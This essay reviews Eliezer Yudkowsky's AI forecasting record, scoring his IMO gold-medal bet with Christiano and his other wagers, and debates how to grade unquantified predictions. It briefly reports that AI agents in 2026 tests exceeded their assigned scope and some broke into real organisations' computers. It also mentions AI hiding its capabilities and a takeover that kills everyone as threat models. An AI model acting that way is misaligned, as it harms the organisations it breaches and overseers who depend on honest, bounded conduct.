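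Yudkowsky had asked much the same of others. He thought anyone whose model was good enough to yield a median of 2050 should also have bold predictions for the nearer future, and he told Christiano to start earning a reputation by publishing some for the next five years. In the same exchange, he said he was trying to write his own account of those years, assuming the world would start to end in 2025, but lacked the stamina for long pieces.

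### Dates he has given since 2022

Since then he has hinted at his timelines several times. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving a child that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten, in 2028 or 2029. In a March 2023 essay calling for AI development to stop, he described the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get the chance to grow up. He has also bet on Manifold, at up to 40%, that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030.

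One reader combined these remarks with the 2021 essay and arrived at a median of 2029. That is more precise than the evidence allows, because a "fair chance" of survival could mean 30% or 80%. His bets are also weak evidence of his beliefs, since nobody could collect winnings after human extinction. Still, the 40% has a deadline, so it can be scored. If he meant it as a credence and humanity survives past the deadline, it will get a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of −0.51, a mild penalty and slightly better than a 50% forecast would get.

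### Knowing the end without the date

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares defend making a confident forecast without giving a date. They argue that it can be easy to predict where a process will end but close to impossible to predict when or how it will get there. Yudkowsky had said something similar in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he was sure that better methods than deep learning existed but was much less able to say when anyone would find them.

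The distinction is sound in general. A doctor can be sure a patient will die some day without knowing the year or the cause. In the 2022 discussion, Elizabeth van Nostrand gave the example of an overpriced stock. An investor may be right that the price will fall and still make no money, because they don't know when it will happen.

Critics reply that this shields the view from testing, and Jotto999's pundit example was an early version of that objection. Christiano made a related point to Yudkowsky in 2021. He thought his own picture of AGI had consequences for the next few years and offered to bet on them. If Yudkowsky's picture had none, he said, that was an important difference between them. The doctor can also draw on billions of earlier deaths, and the investor on how other overpriced stocks behaved. Nobody has seen a superintelligence before, so confidence about how building one would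 end has to come entirely from argument.

The book's central claim would be false if people built AI far more capable than themselves with anything like present methods and were still alive and in control years later. Until then, ordinary years tell us little, because Yudkowsky expects business much as usual until shortly before the end, and those who think he is wrong expect business as usual too. A quiet year would not favor either side if both had given it the same probability.

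For the same reason, the distinction does not support what he said about Metaculus. The forecasters there were predicting when AGI would arrive, not whether it would kill everyone. To know in 2021 that their estimate of 2052 was too late, he had to put more than half of his own probability on earlier years, which is a forecast about timing.

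## The bets that were written down and resolved

In November 2021, a commenter on one of the MIRI conversations told Yudkowsky that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky replied, "My probability is at least 16%." In July 2025, two AI companies announced gold-medal scores.

### How the Olympiad forecast arose

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for students who have not yet started university. They have two sessions of four and a half hours to prove the answers to six problems, each worth 7 points. The score needed for gold varies with how hard the problems are.

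Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for a question about the next few years on which their predictions differed. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs would improve greatly if more people worked on them, and that they might lack only one key trick, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. He would not have been surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an Olympiad win in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of a win by 2024 at about 1%, then at 2%, and the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

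Christiano then read the ten Olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very good theorem prover attempting them. He thought gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in two. In some years, solving four of the six problems was enough for gold, and developers could try again every summer. He raised his figure for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the hardest problem. As he later pointed out, he made this change within a week, without seeing any progress in AI, so his first figures were wrong more about the Olympiad than about AI.

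Christiano published his and Yudkowsky's probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), shortly after OpenAI reported a program that had solved two Olympiad problems. They staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits.

### The wordings and the results

Yudkowsky's 16% forecast originally referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. He called that condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by 16% only as the probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's version required "an AI built before the IMO" to win gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky to ask whether he wanted to go higher than 16%, and afterwards treated the forecast as a flat 16%.

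| What had to happen | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold in one of the years 2022–2025 | 16% | 8% | Happened in 2025 |
| The capability to win gold exists by the end of 2025 | More than 16% | 10%, a figure he gave later | Happened |
| An AI built before the contest solves its hardest problem in one of those years | No number | 4% | Did not happen |

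OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025. According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), an experimental language model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, and three former medalists graded its proofs. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced Google DeepMind's result, which the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both systems solved the same five problems and failed only problem 6. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

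The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him as saying that extra time, hints or a choice among many attempts could turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medalist. Christiano had anticipated some of this in a note on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He allowed an AI to generate many candidate proofs if it chose one itself, but he ruled out a company making a hundred full attempts and reporting the best. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest. Because DeepMind's result was officially graded, the forecast's resolution also does not depend on trusting OpenAI's grading.

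Christiano had specified in advance which problem would count as the hardest. It was problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it was problem 3. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and it was the one problem that both systems missed. In 2024, DeepMind's systems had earned a silver-medal score of 28 while taking longer than contestants are allowed. They solved problem 6, which was algebra, but not problem 3, which was combinatorics and therefore counted as the hardest.

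*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome not very clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. Christiano was right about that problem, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it. Yudkowsky won on the question for which both had given probabilities. A reader of Christiano's post later reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

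### What the scores show

Under both scoring rules Yudkowsky did better, but neither man did well.

| Forecast of gold | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if AI had failed | Log score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.71 | −1.83 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Christiano, 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 | 0.01 | −0.08 |

Both men thought AI would probably not win gold, though Yudkowsky was less sure, so a 50% forecast would have scored better than either of theirs.

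To compare two forecasters, divide the probabilities they gave to what happened:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

A reader who had trusted the two models equally would now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one, which is one bit of evidence. If AI had failed, the same reader would have favoured Christiano's by about 1.1 to one (0.92 / 0.84), or roughly an eighth of a bit.

This asymmetry is why one success says so little. Suppose the two men had made eight separate forecasts at 16% and 8%, and only one of the events had happened. Yudkowsky would gain a factor of 2 from it and lose most of that on the other seven:

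2 × (0.84 / 0.92)⁷ ≈ 1.06

They would score almost the same. One event in eight is also about what either forecaster could expect, since the average would be 1.3 at 16% and 0.6 at 8%. A single forecast can't show whether events to which Yudkowsky gives a 16% chance happen 16% of the time.

Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, readers should give his views twice as much weight. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that doubling was too strong as general advice and moved the remark to a footnote. Readers wanted to know whose understanding of AI was better, but the bet compared only a few hours of thought by each man.

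Both systems were also lucky that problem 3 was easier than usual in 2025. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. If it had been as hard as usual and both systems had missed it, each would have scored 28 and fallen short of gold. Christiano had allowed for an easy year when he moved to 8%, so the easier problem doesn't excuse his forecast, but it is a reason to read less into the result.

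Several other people gave better forecasts than either of them. One commenter on the 2022 post said 30%, for a Brier score of 0.49. Another described betting the new Manifold market down from 58% to 40%, and even 40% would have scored 0.36. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. He was uneasy about this at the time and would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion. Yudkowsky's forecast beat those of Christiano and the Metaculus community, but it gives no reason to prefer his judgement to that of an ordinary deep learning researcher.

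### Whether it tested smooth or sudden progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano had wanted to test their disagreement about takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's version of gradual progress, in which world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky doubted that the public would see such a warning, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI might hide what it could do.

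Christiano said in advance that an AI winning gold in the mathematics contest would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where engineers direct their effort than on gradual scaling. He added that his estimate would rise less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened. He also said the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving, or about extrapolating trends, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

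By 2025 many groups were working on the problem, and progress had been fast but not obviously sudden. DeepMind's score rose from 28 to 35 in a year. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described AI succeeding in turn on tests whose problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. Forecasters had also come to expect the medal sooner, with their median date moving from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. The medal badly surprised anyone still relying on the 2021 date, but not gradualists who had followed the progress since then.

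The result bears more directly on another of Yudkowsky's arguments in the same exchange. He doubted that people can reliably rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead. He recalled asking a gathering of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. One named a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and AI passed it the year after the deadline. Christiano was fairly confident that AI would not win a gold medal within four years, and he was wrong. He had said beforehand that a win would be some evidence that the future is harder to predict than he thought. In his later note, he placed public progress in mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

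### Why they found so few questions

Christiano, who had offered to bet on almost anything, thought Yudkowsky expected too many breaks in measurable trends, overestimated DeepMind's lead, and underestimated how much companies would keep spending. Yudkowsky replied that they both forecast the near future by extending straight-line trends for as long as those trends lasted, so their predictions would be much the same for years.

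Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about romantic chatbots and self-driving cars. Christiano would have been fairly surprised if the chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky guessed that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI could drive freely on ordinary roads, but he worried that cars might earn the $10 billion in some restricted use that existing technology could already handle. They also considered a bet about machine translation. Yudkowsky thought the number of users could jump suddenly, but he wasn't sure that anyone could charge much for it, while Christiano's predictions were mostly about revenue.

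Yudkowsky then named three events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the end of the world. Christiano did not expect the first at all, or the second until after humanity had faced the danger from AI. He proposed terms for the third, which appear in the LessWrong copy of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Christiano admitted it was unsatisfying that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end.

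They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a confident prediction of his own. Christiano reported that they found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky said it would be extremely hard to find any event within five years that he thought was 75% likely and Christiano thought was 25% likely. He mostly spread his near-term forecasts over many possibilities, none of them likely.

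Small disagreements of this kind take a long time to settle anything. If Yudkowsky's 16% is the true probability, the evidence he can expect to gain over Christiano from one such question is

0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.92) ≈ 0.05 bits

If the two forecasts were 75% and 25%, the same formula would give about 0.8 bits. A reader needs about 3.3 bits to favour one man over the other by ten to one, which would take around four questions like that or nearly seventy like the Olympiad.

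### His other wagers

One of Yudkowsky's defenders quoted him as saying that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". The quote doesn't include the odds, so the bet can't be scored from it. He underestimated the speed of progress in that case, whereas in the Olympiad forecast he gave fast progress a higher probability than Christiano did.

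He also lost a bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, whose discovery they announced in 2012. Most particle physicists had expected to find it, so the bet is relevant to how far his judgement should override that of specialists, even though it had nothing to do with AI.

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan, the economist to whom he had explained the case for AI risk in 2016, is still open. Caplan paid him $100 in early 2017. If unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect or spend any winnings after extinction.

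Let p be the probability that AI ends the world before the deadline. If Yudkowsky ignores interest, he gains on average when

100 > 200 × (1 − p)

which means that p is above 50%. But he also has the use of the money for thirteen years. If he could invest it at 2% above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129, and the bet would favour him at any p above 35%. Accepting it therefore does not show that he thought doom by 2030 more likely than not, and with so little at stake he may not have calculated closely. For Caplan, who expects repayment, the bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

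## The predictions he is credited with getting right

Most of the predictions people admire Yudkowsky for had no odds or deadline attached. In the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, one commenter could not find any example in the thread of a good prediction he had made. Another asked what a record that wasn't cherry-picked would look like. Someone replied that he had led the movement to take AI risk seriously when almost nobody was talking about it, and compared this to warning of nuclear war five years before anyone started building the bombs.

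Yudkowsky's supporters credit him with predicting that AI would matter more than other causes, that controlling it would be a hard technical problem, that there would be no agreed warning sign of the danger, and that developers would race ahead anyway. Modest versions of all four have held up fairly well. Other people had made parts of these claims first, and none of them implies that AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

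### AI as the most important cause

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve itself would keep finding further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He called this the intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with the idea and also cites Vinge's 1993 lecture. Yudkowsky was therefore not the first to predict that superhuman AI would be momentous.

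He did reach an early view about priorities, but so did Bostrom. In their mailing-list exchange of December 1998, Bostrom wrote that people should weigh the 150,000 deaths that occur every day against the number of beings who might yet live. Yudkowsky wrote that after billions of years of waiting, the probability of success mattered more than a delay of a few hundred years. Some invented numbers show how the argument works. At 150,000 a day, a year's delay costs about 55 million lives. If ten trillion people could live in a good future, the delay is worth it whenever it raises the chance of that future by more than

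55 million / 10 trillion ≈ 0.0000055

or about one in 180,000. Bostrom developed the idea in his paper "Astronomical Waste" five years later.

This argument favours anything that improves humanity's long-term chances, including work against pandemics and nuclear war. Putting AI first also requires believing that AI is the largest threat, which depends on a probability that Yudkowsky's critics dispute. By 2026, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and the American and Chinese governments were discussing its dangers. AI has clearly become very important, but no event can show that it matters more than every other cause.

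One defender found a more specific success in a forecast that critics count as a failure. In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for superhuman AI. The defender guessed that this implied about a 15% chance of its arriving between 2025 and 2030, while almost everyone else would have said zero and the most thoughtful people perhaps 1%. On these figures, if AGI arrives in those years, Yudkowsky will have given it fifteen times the probability that the most thoughtful people did. But the 15% is the defender's own figure. In October 2000 Yudkowsky's institute published a range of dates that ended in 2020, and if he was 90% sure of it, he had at most 10% left for all other dates. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 would also have done better than Yudkowsky's.

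### Control as a hard technical problem

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted in 1993 that people could keep such a machine confined. In 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a very intelligent machine might have no wish to act morally.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described the design features and mental architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need. He coined the term "Friendly AI" for such a system. According to a 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig were by then describing the idea in the leading AI textbook, including his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. This is strong evidence that he noticed an important problem early, but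 weaker evidence that he judged its difficulty correctly, because in 2001 he still thought he could specify much of the solution himself.

Yudkowsky (2008) later warned, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, that people tend to think they understand AI when they do not. But predicting that something will be "hard" is vague unless the prediction specifies what people will fail to do. Gwern attributes a more specific prediction to him, that methods such as deep learning might well work but would be extremely dangerous when they did, and that developers who fixed faults as they found them would never make such systems reliable enough to release with no limits on what the systems could do.

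Much of that describes the situation in 2026. Developers still find unwanted behaviour after training a system, train it away, and then find more. Millions of people also use these systems without disaster, because the systems are not yet powerful enough for one failure to be fatal. Gwern's version concerns systems that are that powerful, so it remains untested. MIRI's failure to find a solution in twenty years doesn't settle the matter either, since the problem may be very hard or MIRI's method may be poor.

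### The missing fire alarm

The claim about warning signs is the easiest of the four to test. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. A student who was alone responded 75% of the time. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When the researchers put three real students together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each of the three had acted as readily as a student alone, the chance of a whole group doing nothing would have been

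0.25³ ≈ 1.6%

Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thought there would be no such alarm for AGI, so people who planned to start work on alignment when AGI was close would wait for a signal that never came. He argued against waiting with an example borrowed from Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day, and anyone who preferred to wait would have to say what they planned to do and when.

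He also pointed to a survey in which AI researchers put full automation 44 years away under one wording and 121 years away under another. The researchers who gave the later date had first been asked about several specific jobs, and a reader of the essay suggested that part of the gap may have arisen because they felt they had to place "all occupations" later than any of those jobs. Even so, researchers whose estimates can shift by 77 years with the wording are unlikely to agree on when to be alarmed.

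*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. AI systems achieved these, but there was still no wide agreement that AGI was near. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and people still disagreed. Yudkowsky was right that no milestone would bring wide agreement, and his prediction was clear enough that one universally accepted milestone would have proved him wrong. The underlying observation was older, since AI researchers had joked for decades that "AI" means whatever machines cannot do yet.

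The AI researcher Oren Etzioni took the opposite view, that certain achievements would serve as canaries in a coal mine and give people time to respond. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum user replied that this helps only if there is ample time between those achievements and AGI. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had put Go on a private list of things to expect shortly before the end, and became far more worried when AlphaGo won. Another doubted that anyone had described Go that way in advance. Someone else suggested that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so researchers could choose a milestone in advance and train themselves to act on it.

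Yudkowsky's second prediction in the same essay, about how people would behave without an alarm, has held up less well. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who do not act without one will "not act at all until after it’s essentially over, in the average case". Critics can point to a good deal of action that came sooner. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had placed talk of Friendly AI two levels beyond what AI researchers already thought daring. Eight years later, six researchers, some of them at Google and OpenAI, published a technical paper on AI safety, which his 2017 essay cites as proof that useful work was possible.

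Wider concern followed the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. None of these people waited for AGI, or for everyone to agree that it was close. A defender can answer that they have done far too little, and Yudkowsky did allow for action that comes "too late to help much". But he didn't specify how much help would count, so that part of the forecast is consistent with almost any amount of activity short of success.

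### The race between developers

Vinge argued in 1993 that bans on advanced AI would fail, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. In 2000 Yudkowsky himself hoped to build advanced AI before anyone else. He made Vinge's point most clearly in 2022, in "AGI Ruin", where he expected other developers to catch up with the leader within two years. Several well-funded companies were already competing by then, so predicting that they would continue took much less foresight than predicting a race in the 1990s would have.

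AI companies have mostly behaved as Yudkowsky expected, acknowledging the danger while continuing to train larger systems. In 2026, though, some of them suspended part of their training for weeks or held back a model because of safety problems, and the heads of several leading companies said publicly that development should slow down. Competition therefore did not make all restraint impossible, although the restraint has been brief so far and spending has kept rising. Yudkowsky's warnings are closer to predicting this outcome than to predicting no restraint at all, but he never said how much restraint would count against him.

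He may also have helped to start the race. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind to find funding when few investors took the idea seriously. If so, the forecast came true partly because of him, which makes it less impressive as a prediction of what would have happened without him.

### What the events of 2026 can show

In tests in 2026, agents built by more than one company went beyond the scope they had been given, and some broke into the computers of real organisations. This behaviour fits the old argument that a system pursuing a goal will take useful steps that nobody authorised. The same year, employees and former employees joined company leaders in asking for slower development. After these events, it is hard to think that concern about AI was a mistake.

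They do much less to settle the argument between people who were already concerned. Suppose a reader starts by giving equal weight to three views, and that people holding each view would have given the events of 2026 the probabilities in the table, which are invented.

| View | Weight before | Probability given to such events | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk deserves no attention | 33% | 20% | 11% |
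| The risk is serious, but extinction is unlikely | 33% | 70% | 39% |
| Extinction is almost certain | 33% | 90% | 50% |

The evidence counts heavily against the first view. It favors the third over the second by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, because both groups expected trouble. Christiano, for example, expected weaker systems to fail in ways that people could study before stronger ones arrived, which fairly describes what happened. The evidence would not favor the third view over the second if the second group had been as sure as the third that agents would misbehave in tests.

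Near-certain extinction also requires much more to go wrong. Later, far more capable systems would have to behave in the same way, people would have to fail to notice or correct it, and the resulting attempt to take control would have to succeed and kill everyone. Someone who gives each of these steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 73% for all three. To reach 99%, they would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step. Yudkowsky would object to this calculation because he thinks survival is what requires many things to go right. In 2026, people detected the agents' misconduct and survived it, but this doesn't show which way of counting is better, because both he and his critics would have expected that outcome with systems of that strength.

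The calls for slower development are weaker evidence than the agents' behaviour. Company leaders know their own systems well, but some learned to worry from Yudkowsky or people he influenced. A company may also have commercial reasons to want its rivals to slow down. Even someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% has ample reason to ask for a slowdown.

### Credit for being first

Ngo thought people judging Yudkowsky should consider how strongly effective altruists had moved toward his views over the previous decade, which Ngo considered much more compelling evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. He also thought that people who now find the arguments for AI risk obvious forget how much worse than Yudkowsky they would have been at inventing them, and how many foolish things they would have said in his position.

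The shift in opinion towards Yudkowsky's views is stronger evidence for them if people were persuaded independently. Suppose each person who checks the arguments and is persuaded multiplies the odds in his favour by 1.5. Five people who do so independently multiply the odds by about 7.6, but if one person checks and the other four follow, the factor is only 1.5. Effective altruists read the same essays and knew each other, so the true factor lies somewhere in between.

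Some commenters questioned how much of the movement he had caused. Shah thought Yudkowsky's effect was probably good overall, because he got people to work on alignment earlier. But Shah was unsure how many fewer people would be working on it without Yudkowsky, since Bostrom might still have published *Superintelligence* and Russell might still have given talks about the problem. Shah had also heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss the subject as something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and he wondered whether forceful rhetoric had drawn people toward the wrong problems.

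A harsher critic drew on Karnofsky's retrospective. Karnofsky had found the message of *Superintelligence* very similar to MIRI's but more clearly and carefully stated. The critic argued that even an average advocate would have won his support about four years sooner. Gwern answered that it is "hard to be convincing when you don't exist". This is a good reply about the early 2000s, when hardly anyone else was making the case, but it's weaker for the years just before *Superintelligence*, when Bostrom was also working on the subject.

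In a side dispute, Habryka said that Yudkowsky deserved more credit than anyone for the community's habit of making bets and stating probabilities. A commenter pointed out that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and that Tetlock had published his study of expert forecasts in 2005, both before Yudkowsky began the Sequences. Others said they had learned the habit from Tetlock or Caplan. After reading some mailing-list threads from the late 1990s, Habryka decided that much of this culture would have appeared without Yudkowsky, but he still thought Yudkowsky was the person most responsible for it.

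Garfinkel did not think the size of Yudkowsky's influence mattered, because being influential doesn't make someone accurate. He illustrated this with the comparison to the covid laboratory theory, the magnetic storm thought experiment, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Garfinkel argued that if the physicist who first developed many-worlds were still alive, he would not necessarily be the best person to ask whether it is true.

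The commenter who wanted to credit Yudkowsky for deciding to publish added that readers also learn something from the many clever people who considered his ideas and agreed. The decision to publish counts against Garfinkel's argument, because choosing to spend decades on something reflects a belief about what matters, and that belief can be right or wrong. Other people's agreement doesn't count against it, because they could have thought over the same ideas and accepted or rejected them even if the ideas had come from a storm.

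On that measure Yudkowsky did well. Around 2000 he was organising his life around two technologies, and only one of them has arrived in anything like the form he feared. That is still impressive for someone guessing decades ahead, and it is a good reason to listen when he says a subject needs attention. But a 5% chance of extinction would have justified the work as well as a 99% chance, so his choice of subject is little evidence for one estimate over the other.

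## How to score predictions that were never given as numbers

Yudkowsky has said that he, Hassabis and Amodei have good track records on AI. He meant that each had made bold claims about where the field was going and had been right, as Hassabis was about deep learning and Amodei about larger networks. They made these claims without stating probabilities, which Brier and log scores require. Most of the claims that Yudkowsky's admirers and critics cite from him also lack probabilities, so a verdict on his record depends on whether and how people score such claims.

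### What counts as a track record

Jotto999 would reserve the term "track record" for a set of clear forecasts registered in advance with probabilities. In this narrow sense, Yudkowsky has hardly any track record, good or bad.

Bensinger thought this narrow use of "track record" would cause confusion. His example was Linus Pauling, a great chemist who later argued badly for huge doses of vitamin C. Most people would count both as part of Pauling's record, though neither was a set of probabilities about future events. Bensinger added that if people adopt the narrow sense, track records will matter much less, because they will cover only a small part of what anyone knows about a thinker. Even if every influential effective altruist had made a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks over the previous ten years, he thought the results would supply perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence about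 how well each of them reasons about AGI. The exception would be if somebody predicted progress in machine learning accurately for years, which would show him that the field is more predictable than he and Yudkowsky believe.

He also accused Jotto999 of applying the phrase unevenly. Jotto999 had objected when Yudkowsky claimed a good track record based on verbal claims, but had then shared Garfinkel's post, which relied on failures of the same kind. Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's list was not a track record either. But when someone without scored forecasts says he anticipates events well, others can fairly point to things he said that look wrong. Such examples are a good answer to Yudkowsky's boast, but they would not justify ranking him below other people without similar evidence about them.

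Jotto999 accepted that bets are some evidence, though weaker than a long series of scored forecasts. Van Nostrand proposed a compromise, which Bensinger endorsed and posted under Jotto999's essay. She said that precise forecasting is just one kind of prediction and suits only a small share of problems, often not the most important ones, but is much harder to fake. She found Nassim Taleb's idea of "black swans" (rare, unforeseen events with large effects) useful, but was annoyed that journalists credit Taleb whenever anything unexpected happens.

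Another commenter suggested that nobody needs a scoring rule, because someone who keeps getting good results over many years must be predicting something correctly, even if they never write it down. Jotto999 answered with the example of Elon Musk, who has been extremely successful but is well known for getting dates wrong. Yudkowsky's success in building a movement likewise shows that he is good at some things, but not that his probabilities are accurate.

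### Writing the test afterwards

If a claim came without a test, a grader can write one later. A commenter under the post by Jotto999 explained why this is difficult. Suppose someone had predicted in 1970 that more of the coming progress would be in computers than in rockets. They were plainly right, but any single test might fit the words of the prediction and miss its meaning. Jotto999 suggested using several tests together:

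- the share of the economy that comes from computing, compared with rocketry
- the growth in power of the largest computer, compared with the growth in the longest distance a rocket has travelled
- the number of people who own a computer, compared with the number who have flown in a rocket
- the fall in the price of a calculation, compared with the fall in the price of lifting a kilogram into space

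If computers win on all four tests, it hardly matters which one the forecaster had in mind, but if they win on only two, the prediction was too vague to score.

Christiano used a test of this kind on Hanson, who had put human-level AI about 300 years away. Hanson had asked researchers in various fields how far they had come toward human ability. Melanie Mitchell, who works on analogies, answered that her field had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. In 2022 Christiano took ten random puzzles of the sort she had studied, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another string in the same way. He gave them to an OpenAI language model, which got nine right. In the one it missed, a becomes ab and the solver has to change z to match. The model added a b to the z, and Christiano presumed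 that the intended answer was to add a y.

He deserves some credit for using puzzles from Mitchell's own field and picking them at random. But he chose the test after he knew what language models could do, and someone defending her estimate could say that letter-string puzzles test only a small part of human analogy-making. The result still counts heavily against a forecast of 400 years, because a field that had covered only 5% of the distance should not be close to solving one of its standard problems.

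In another exchange, Habryka predicted in 2022 that teams of about ten people would keep advancing the frontier of AI. Christiano thought this was quickly becoming less plausible as projects grew. They also disagreed about the size of past teams. Habryka recalled that OpenAI had about thirty people when it released GPT-2, while Christiano said that far fewer than ten had worked on it. Ten months later Zack Davis, a LessWrong user, copied OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, removed the headings and duplicates, and counted 290 names. He noted that the list included lawyers and product managers, whom Habryka might not want to count.

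Habryka accepted Davis's count as evidence against him, but pointed out that he had also expected huge teams to keep contributing. He said he had moved away from his earlier view over the previous year, though he still expected small groups to be less than a year behind the leaders. The count was exact, but nobody had said beforehand how many names would settle the question.

Sometimes the exact wording of a prediction is also uncertain. One reader remembered Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that a program able to beat Go champions would be a sign of real progress toward AGI. The reader counted this as a success because AI achievements came faster from about the time of AlphaGo. Jotto999 asked how anyone could score "a sign of real progress". The reader also had not written the remark down until 2022, six years after learning that AlphaGo had won.

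### Forecasters who grade themselves

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by stating in advance how each prediction will be judged and later publishing the grades. State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the AI industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the people who made the prediction grade it as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a one-line reason, never editing the original wording. A partial means that the prediction was right in direction but failed some condition, for example because a company other than the one named did what they had predicted.

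They have given themselves half credit for partials, and the table adds the most generous treatment for comparison.

| Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count as nothing | Partials count half | Partials count in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 from 2018 to 2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The ten from 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

How partly correct predictions are scored makes a moderate difference over all eight years, but for the 2025 predictions it decides whether the record looks terrible or quite good. Much of the dispute about Yudkowsky concerns claims that a grader would have to call partly correct, such as his picture of an AI improving itself in a basement. AI has begun to improve itself, but inside large companies.

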